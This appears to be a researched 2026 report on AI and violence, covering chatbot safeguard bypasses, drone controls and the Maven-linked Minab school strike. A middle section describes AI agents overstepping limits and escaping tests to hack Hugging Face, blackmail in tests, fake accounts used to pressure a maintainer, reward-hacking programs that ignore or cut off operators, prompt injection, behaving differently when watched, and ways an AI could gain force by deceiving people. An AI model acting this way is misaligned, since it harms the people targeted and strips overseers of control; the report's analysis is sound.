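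A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags many more innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence, and a scanner judges 99 percent of users correctly. It would flag 99 of the planners along with about a million others, including novelists, worried parents and people making dark jokes. Human reviewers can dismiss most of these, but they see only the conversation. Reporting every doubtful case would overwhelm the police and expose many private conversations.

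Refusals are unreliable too. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but its investigators bypassed them with common techniques. According to the German broadcaster DW, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. A subheading in the Inquirer's version of the article, *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), gives this as one-third of chatbots instead of requests. A persistent user can rephrase a request or try another model, so a refusal rate for single requests overstates the protection.

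AI companies told The New York Times in July 2026 that their safeguards had improved significantly since Boko Haram used AI in 2024. GAO's results suggest that any improvement was not enough. On 3 December a coalition of American prosecutors asked the companies to do more to stop people from planning gun violence with their products (Associated Press, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

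Drone makers can limit where their products fly. In 2017 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software to block flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria. In January 2025 it replaced most of its fixed no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. American rules also require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps the police find a careless pilot. Neither measure is much use against a drone built from parts.

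The police can detect drones by radar or radio and jam some of them. In the United States, a law from December 2025 extended the power to disable threatening drones to trained state and local police. Jamming works best against the remotely piloted drones that armed groups mostly use today, and would be less effective against drones with terminal guidance. A disabled drone that carries explosives could also fall into a crowd.

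### Models that anyone can download

Most company safeguards depend on the company running the model. Open-weight models run on the user's own computer, where the developer cannot read the conversations or suspend an account. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

Safeguards on commercial services still have some value. Boko Haram's units paid for subscriptions and managed accounts on several platforms, although Meta and DeepSeek, whose chatbots they used, also offered models for download. Hosted services are easier to use and usually more capable, and running a strong model privately takes expensive hardware. But stricter commercial services would push determined attackers towards open models, which become more capable with each generation.

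Controls on materials and tips from people who notice something odd work the same way whichever AI model an attacker uses. Park allegedly bought his chemicals online in several transactions over more than two years. Bartkus' relatives knew the two men were running experiments in the garage, but none of them reported concerns.

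## Could an AI system start an attack that nobody ordered?

An attack could begin without an order from anyone with the authority to use force. A weapon could malfunction, an outsider could take it over, an AI agent could do harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it, or an AI system could pursue aims of its own. Malfunctioning weapons have killed people, and outsiders have steered drones off course. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. There is no documented case of an AI agent physically attacking anyone on its own initiative.

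### Four routes to an unordered attack

The routes differ mostly in how much access they require.

| Route | Machines | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A loaded weapon that can fire by itself, or a plant's controllers | None | Someone to switch the machine on |
| Takeover by an outsider | A weapon or plant that obeys remote commands or outside data | A radio link, update channel or data feed that the outsider can reach | The outsider |
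| Assigned goal, harmful means | Whatever the agent's tools can reach | Often wider access than the task requires | A user who sets the goal and does not check the steps |
| Aims of its own | Machines that nobody gave it for this purpose | Enough to act, and to keep running when people try to stop it | Helpers to carry, supply and repair things |

A malfunction is the simplest way an attack could start without an order. In October 2007 an automatic anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African exercise and killed nine soldiers. The press at first suspected the gun's computer, but officials later blamed a mechanical fault. Software can also mislabel a bus as a rocket launcher even when it works as its developers built it, a problem a later section covers.

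An outsider needs a way in. Ukraine has sent Russian attack drones off course, some of them into Belarus, by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals. Language models add another way in, because they cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from other text that they read. An outsider can therefore hide a command in a document or on a web page, a trick called prompt injection. If the model only summarises reports, the worst result is a false summary. If it can also send drones to new positions, the outsider may be able to send them too. (An insider at the developer could build in a hidden loyalty, which a later section discusses.)

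Claude came close to the third route when it tried, unprompted, to reach the control system of Monterrey's water utility. If one of the passwords it tried had worked, it would have had access to the city's water controls before anyone had decided to attack the water supply.

A system with aims of its own would keep pursuing them from one task to the next, whatever its users asked for. An investigator who sees only one incident may find it hard to tell whether the system was pursuing its own aim or an assigned one. One clue is whether the system stops when its task is done, since an agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task has no reason to continue afterwards.

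### A score that leaves out restraint

Goal misspecification means giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers want. The software then does exactly what they rewarded, without any bug or malice.

Suppose developers train a program to defend a simulated base. Thirty hostile drones and 20 harmless aircraft approach. The program earns 10 points for each hostile drone it destroys. A simulated operator approves or refuses each shot, but the program loses no points for firing after a refusal or for destroying a harmless aircraft.

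A program that waits for approval might destroy only 24 of the drones and score 240, because the operator is sometimes too slow. A program that fires at everything scores 300 but also shoots down 20 harmless aircraft. Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores higher, so the program learns to ignore the operator.

The developers then subtract 20 points for each harmless aircraft the program fires at. Firing at everything now scores 300 − 400 = −100, so the program becomes more selective. But a shot at an aircraft that has probability *p* of being hostile earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above two-thirds. The program will therefore fire at an aircraft that it rates 70 percent likely to be hostile, even after the operator has refused.

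Next the developers subtract 50 points for firing after a refusal. The program can avoid that penalty by firing before the operator can answer. If the simulation allows it, the program could also cut the link that carries the refusals. Each penalty closes one loophole, and the developers have to think of the next loophole before the program finds it.

A lock that blocks the weapon until a person approves, and that the program cannot operate, is more reliable than using the score to restrain the program. Waiting for approval can let drones through, as with the six that got past the slow operator, so a commander under heavy attack may want the lock removed.

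### The 2023 "rogue drone" story

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a very similar story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone killed the operator who was keeping it from its targets. PolitiFact reports that, later in the story, the drone learned not to kill the operator and destroyed the communication tower instead.

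The society's report of the summit gave the impression that the Air Force had run this simulation. The story spread widely, and TWZ, a defence news site, presented it as an Air Force test. Journalists had some reason to believe it because the speaker was in charge of AI testing.

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction that the society added on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right about a drone with a badly designed score, but the story is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

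### What AI agents did in tests

The evidence comes from computer tests that didn't involve weapons. In June 2025 Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and could read the company's emails, where it might learn that another system was about to replace it. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage.

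*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the most extreme scenario, in which an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen. The models often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency. Anthropic's researchers called this scenario "highly improbable" and had designed it so that the model's goal conflicted with the executive's survival. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this in practice. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real-world cases.

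In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which runs an online hub for AI models and data. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit known software flaws. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The models found a way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the benchmark.

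After outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) put the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion at roughly 700. Early accounts had described only one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face said the intrusion exposed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but it found no changes to its public models.

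Experts disagreed on whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agents had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word only in the sense that the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended. On both descriptions OpenAI set the goal, so the agents were pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means.

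Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so these cases are weaker evidence of a willingness to harm real people. Anthropic did not blame the error alone, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

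Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as bad. Its first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, which is the more relevant total. Four incidents among 9.2 million transcripts is a low rate, though many of those tasks presumably gave Claude no reason to attack anything.

Britain's AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in one of its tests, so the error that partly excuses Claude in those cases was absent. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents took 19 such actions in total, according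 to Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026).

AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In this kind of attack, called a supply-chain attack, everyone who later installs the software also installs the malicious code. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

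In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulated copies of the original to examine whether Mythos 5 had taken the maintainer for part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

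In the 2026 incidents, the developers or testers had switched off or loosened the safeguards and told the models to hack something. An agent that goes too far after being told to hack is less alarming than an office assistant that starts hacking unprompted. But a military or criminal user may also want a model without safeguards and give it an aggressive goal, so the test conditions resemble the uses that matter most here.

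### METR's review of Anthropic's risk estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intend. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in several other cases.

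Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

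The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions. Since the review criticises Anthropic's methods quite sharply, the veto probably did not soften it much.

A low risk estimate based on models' limited capabilities becomes less reassuring with each stronger model. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reports that the model solved some tasks that no public model it had previously evaluated could solve, and that the tests could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In an open-ended task, the model chose poor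 measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A long physical operation would involve many decisions of that kind, with fewer chances to try again.

Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested or monitored, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring than it seems.

### How an AI system might gain physical force

Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that AI agents smarter than any human may exist within a couple of years, with "drives and desires" that differ from those of the people overseeing them. This is a forecast, whereas the incidents of 2026 all began with goals that people had assigned.

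An AI system acting without orders would have no hands and probably no weapons at first. People who take the danger seriously argue that political leaders get others to fire weapons for them, and that an AI system could try the same by persuading, paying or deceiving people. It could win over people who already wanted to attack the target, or hire strangers with money it had earned or stolen. It could also send soldiers a forged order, or split a plan into errands that look harmless so that no helper understood the whole.

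People do carry out attacks for employers they have only dealt with online. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken instructions online from accounts linked to Russia's Wagner Group. An AI system could have written the same messages. Mythos 5's fake accounts are the closest an AI agent is known to have come to this kind of manipulation outside a simulation, though the aim was access to software, not physical force.

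Sceptics answer that force depends on supplies, repair and people's continued cooperation. Drones need batteries, explosives and crews. The data centre that runs the AI system needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and engineers, who can also switch it off. An AI system that started a war against its own suppliers would soon stop working. Any helper may also refuse, take the money and do nothing, or call the police. Earl and his accomplices went to prison even though their Russian contacts had state backing.

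This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system could sustain a long campaign alone. It is weaker against a single attack, which would be over before the system needed repairs. Dependence on people also wouldn't restrain an agent that was only pursuing an assigned task and gave no weight to its own survival. People could also help a system unknowingly. An army that relied on a targeting system would keep it powered and repaired for as long as it seemed useful, even after it had begun to pursue the wrong goal.

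The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many people would have to help and how soon one of those helpers would notice something wrong. More capable robots and automated factories would reduce the number of people needed. For now, it would probably be easier for an AI system to misuse weapons and machinery that people had already connected to it than to build its own force.

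## How the wrong target gets approved

A wrong target can pass through the whole kill chain when software mislabels an object, or a database still lists a building under its former use, and the people who should catch the mistake approve the strike. This can happen without a malfunction, an intruder or a machine with its own aims. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, such a mistake led to an attack on a primary school in the town of Minab that killed at least 157 people, most of them children.

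### Why recognition software makes mistakes

Recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled. It learns which shapes, edges and shadows tend to appear in pictures labelled "launcher", but not what a rocket launcher is for. It works well on new pictures that resemble the old ones and can fail badly on others. Snow, dust, a low sun, a different camera or a steeper angle may be enough to cause an error.

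In 2021, Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental program trained to find a single missile in images from a sensor that viewed it at a slant. When the Air Force gave the program images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time. Its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90 percent.

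A program calculates its confidence from the patterns it has learned, so it can give a high score to an unfamiliar object that shares those patterns, such as a fire engine with its ladder raised. The analysts then have no low score to alert them to the mistake.

Crews use camouflage to make vehicles look different from the pictures the targeting software was trained on. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. The zebra stripes on Russian vehicles probably work by breaking up the outline that the software has learned. Developers can add striped vehicles to the training pictures, and the stripes then make the vehicles easier to detect, at least until crews paint something else. An accuracy figure may therefore be out of date within months.

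People who know software is watching can also change how they move. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes eight US Marines who spent several days helping engineers train a program to detect approaching people, then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The program had learned what walking people look like, and it detected none of the eight.

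Decoys fool both people and software. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and The Washington Post reported that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them.

An army's response to missed targets and wasted missiles can endanger civilians. Users choose the confidence score above which the software raises an alert. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under lorry covers, the army may lower that threshold to find them, but the software will then also flag more ordinary lorries.

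The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has presumably improved since then. The Pentagon does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures, although its officials have given many figures for speed. A single percentage also doesn't show how many alerts are false, which a reviewer needs to know.

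### How many alerts are right

Suppose that software examines 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are real targets. It detects 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It therefore raises 900 true alerts and 1,980 false ones (2 percent of 99,000), so only 31 percent of its alerts are right, even though it labels about 98 percent of all the objects correctly. The false alerts outnumber the true ones because harmless objects are so much more common than targets.

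People then review the alerts. Careful reviewers might keep 95 percent of the true alerts and remove 80 percent of the false ones. Hurried reviewers might keep as many true alerts but remove only 40 percent of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| After careful review | 855 | 396 | 68% |
| After hurried review | 855 | 1,188 | 42% |

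The software is the same in both cases, but the hurried reviewers approve 792 more wrong targets. An army therefore has to test its reviewers as well as its software to know how often it will attack the wrong target.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on how many real targets are left. Late in a war, the enemy may have lost or hidden most of its launchers. If only 100 of the 100,000 objects are real targets, the same software raises 90 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about 4 percent are right. Reviewers who learned to trust it in the first week may not notice the change.

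The example overstates the reviewers' accuracy because it treats their mistakes as unrelated to the software's. In practice, when the software misreads a blurred image, the reviewer often will too. Reviewers can remove more false alerts if they check different evidence, such as a second sensor or a report from the ground, but that takes longer.

News reports tend to use "accuracy" for two different percentages. The 90 percent in this example is the share of real targets that the software finds, while the 90 percent that Israeli officers gave for Lavender was the share of checked names that the program had got right. A program can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

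### One target every 86 seconds

On the first day in Iran, there were about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. That average doesn't measure how long anyone had to think about each target.

If 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock and share the targets, each has almost 29 minutes per target. With 100 reviewers, each has nearly two and a half hours. The 86 seconds would apply only to a person who had to approve every target, such as a senior commander or a lawyer, and that person would probably approve a list instead of opening a thousand files.

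Much of the work also came before the war. Newswav, citing The Washington Post, describes reams of intelligence for each target, some of it several years old. A planner may have spent days on a building in 2024 to avoid having that work to do in February 2026. But even a careful file describes a place as it was when someone last looked. Officials reportedly added hundreds of locations shortly before the war, which made the list harder to recheck.

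The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit over 3,000 targets in the first days and that human review was underfunded. This suggests reviewers were short of time, but it would be more useful to know how many minutes they spent on each target and how old the newest evidence in each file was. A reviewer could spend an hour on a file and still approve a strike on a school if all the evidence predated the school.

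### Why reviewers agree with the software

Reviewers with enough time may still accept a wrong answer because of automation bias. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

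The students had the information they needed on their screens. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Experts do better, but only by less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Radiologists are probably a better guide than students to how image analysts would perform, since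 radiologists and analysts both interpret ambiguous pictures for a living.

The largest study with a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, with AI industries of very different sizes, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They varied whether participants received advice, whether it came from a human analyst or an algorithm, and how competent they made the adviser sound, then looked at who changed their answers.

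People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described.

The participants were survey respondents from the general public with no military training, and no lives were at stake. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random but could not do the same with people's experience with AI. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education, so the study doesn't prove that training would remove the bias. The results are still a reason for armies to test how a short course on AI affects their analysts' judgement, because the course might increase their confidence faster than their skill.

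More accurate software could make the remaining errors harder to catch. In an experiment modelled on airport screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for objects. People missed the object 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. A reviewer who has just confirmed 200 correct proposals is in a similar position when the first wrong one comes up.

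None of these experiments tested soldiers who approve real strikes. Real operators have trusted automated systems with fatal results, as when Patriot missile crews attacked friendly aircraft in 2003 (covered in a later section). But the size of the effect in a headquarters that uses Maven is not publicly known.

### The attack on the school

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 in the morning. At the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, far to the south, staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. Hundreds of pupils are believed to have been in the building then. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions about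 ten minutes later.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound.

Airwars, a London-based group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name. They included 123 children, none older than 13, and 26 staff members. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. The higher figure comes from Iranian state media.

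### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty analysis of satellite images, which show that a wall dividing the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

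According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official, speaking on condition of anonymity, gave the Associated Press a similar account of an analyst whose discovery did not spread far enough.

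The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to the New York Times, this particular record may also have received little attention because Iran's navy was not among the top priorities of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China.

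The New York Times also reported that the images planners used were seven years old, according to The Decoder. The age of the images is only part of the explanation, because pictures from 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, which were all there by 2017. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or those who did trusted the database label more than the picture.

The military has a second safeguard, a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre was working on updates until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the centre's wider programme began in 2022 and that the administration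 ended it in 2025. The programme called for measures including real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack.

Commanders may also have known that their information was old. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites anonymous sources who say that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Target vetting, an optional military procedure, checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war but that nobody has established whether it used this procedure.

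Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, said Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier wars. Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site beforehand, and linked their absence to the staff cuts.

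"Recommended" could mean that Maven picked the site out of a large database, or only that it ranked a target planners had chosen years earlier. Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, says that Central Command officers created the target coordinates. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says unnamed Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets.

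### Official findings and anonymous accounts

The most detailed official finding so far comes from a fact-finding mission of three independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door.

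*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the experts found no evidence that anyone had used the school for military purposes and judged that it was clearly identifiable as civilian. They concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object.

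YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) adds that the mission found two hits a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The outlet campaigns for human rights and its article is anonymous, but EconoTimes also reports that the mission counted two cruise missiles. In July the Associated Press had been unable to verify the number.

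The mission interviewed 73 people for its whole report, which also covers Iran's violent crackdown on protesters, and used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. These sources are good evidence of what hit the building but weaker evidence of what American officers knew, so the mission probably based its finding of recklessness on how visible the school was.

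The Reuters story reports that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which does not fit the other accounts well. If so, somebody had recently decided to attack that building, and the outdated record was not the only error. The Associated Press story and the UN's own news summary, reproduced in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), do not mention a commander.

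The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an anonymous official, and that a formal investigation would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command then kept it. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. CNN's other sources said that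 the Pentagon was in "damage control" and had not ordered the usual in-depth review by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published the investigation nor announced a date for its release. Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. It does not appear to have come out since. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) assessed the strike in mid-November from the available evidence. By contrast, after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

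| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school, which was the aim point | The UN mission | Published finding, which the US government rejects |
| An analyst identified the school in 2019 | An unnamed official, via the Associated Press; the Los Angeles Times, via The Decoder | Anonymous, but two outlets agree |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | CNN's sources, via Cohen | Anonymous |
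| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Bloomberg's sources, via EconoTimes | Anonymous, from people in the internal review |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Bloomberg, via EconoTimes | Unconfirmed, though the staff cuts are well documented |

### Old data, human neglect or AI

Former military leaders told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. The dates support them, since the database record became wrong between 2013 and 2016, when the wall went up, and Project Maven began only in 2017. Maven could not correct the record. No published account describes recognition software mistaking the school for a barracks.

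Armies have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, a quarter of a century before Minab, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to attack a Yugoslav military supply office but located the wrong building, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead.

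Those who blame AI can point to the number of targets. The CIA proposed only that one target in the 1999 campaign, so its staff had plenty of time to check it. In Iran, planners handled more than 1,000 in a day. Software that turns old records into a ranked list of targets within minutes lets a headquarters attack more of them than its staff can recheck. It may also make the records look more trustworthy than they are. A label typed into a database years ago appears on the same screen as this morning's satellite image, and a busy reviewer may assume the system has compared the two.

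Removing each factor in turn helps weigh the two explanations. If one reviewer had compared a recent image with the record, the strike would probably not have happened, with or without Maven. Without Maven, planners using the same database would still have found the school listed as a military building. They might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and left out what seemed to be a minor naval building, but nobody has published where Maven ranked it.

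The evidence therefore points mainly to neglected data and to people who did not check it. If CNN's sources are right that warnings were bypassed, that was worse than neglect. Maven probably contributed by quickly passing the error on to people who trusted the system too much, but this claim rests on anonymous accounts. The Pentagon could largely settle the matter by releasing records showing when the site was added to the strike list, who or what proposed it, which warnings reviewers saw and how long they spent reviewing it.

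Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike cannot be reduced to "a blameless mistake", and attributing it to old data should not make it seem blameless. Databases go out of date when organisations don't pay people to maintain them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

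A single strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and finds that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate. This contradicts the Pentagon's more optimistic claims, but it doesn't prove that the software caused the deaths. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and attacked far more often, which would have increased the harm whatever technology it used.

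### What the military changed afterwards

According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts tell whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also draws on more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

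These changes fit the error at Minab well. Some targeting experts had suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which might have caught a playground visible since 2017. AI seems better suited to this task than people are, because a program can recheck thousands of old files overnight, and wrongly flagging a real barracks as a civilian site need not kill anyone.

But Maven still can't correct the official database. If it flags a building as a school, a person has to change the record, or the next planner may see the same wrong entry. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. In February, commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence, and a commander in a similar hurry could ignore the new warnings too. A stricter rule would automatically block a target until someone had confirmed it with recent evidence. That would slow the first day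 of a war, and it is unclear whether the new procedures include such a rule.

### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the witnesses were concerned with software that influences a decision while a person remains formally responsible for it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

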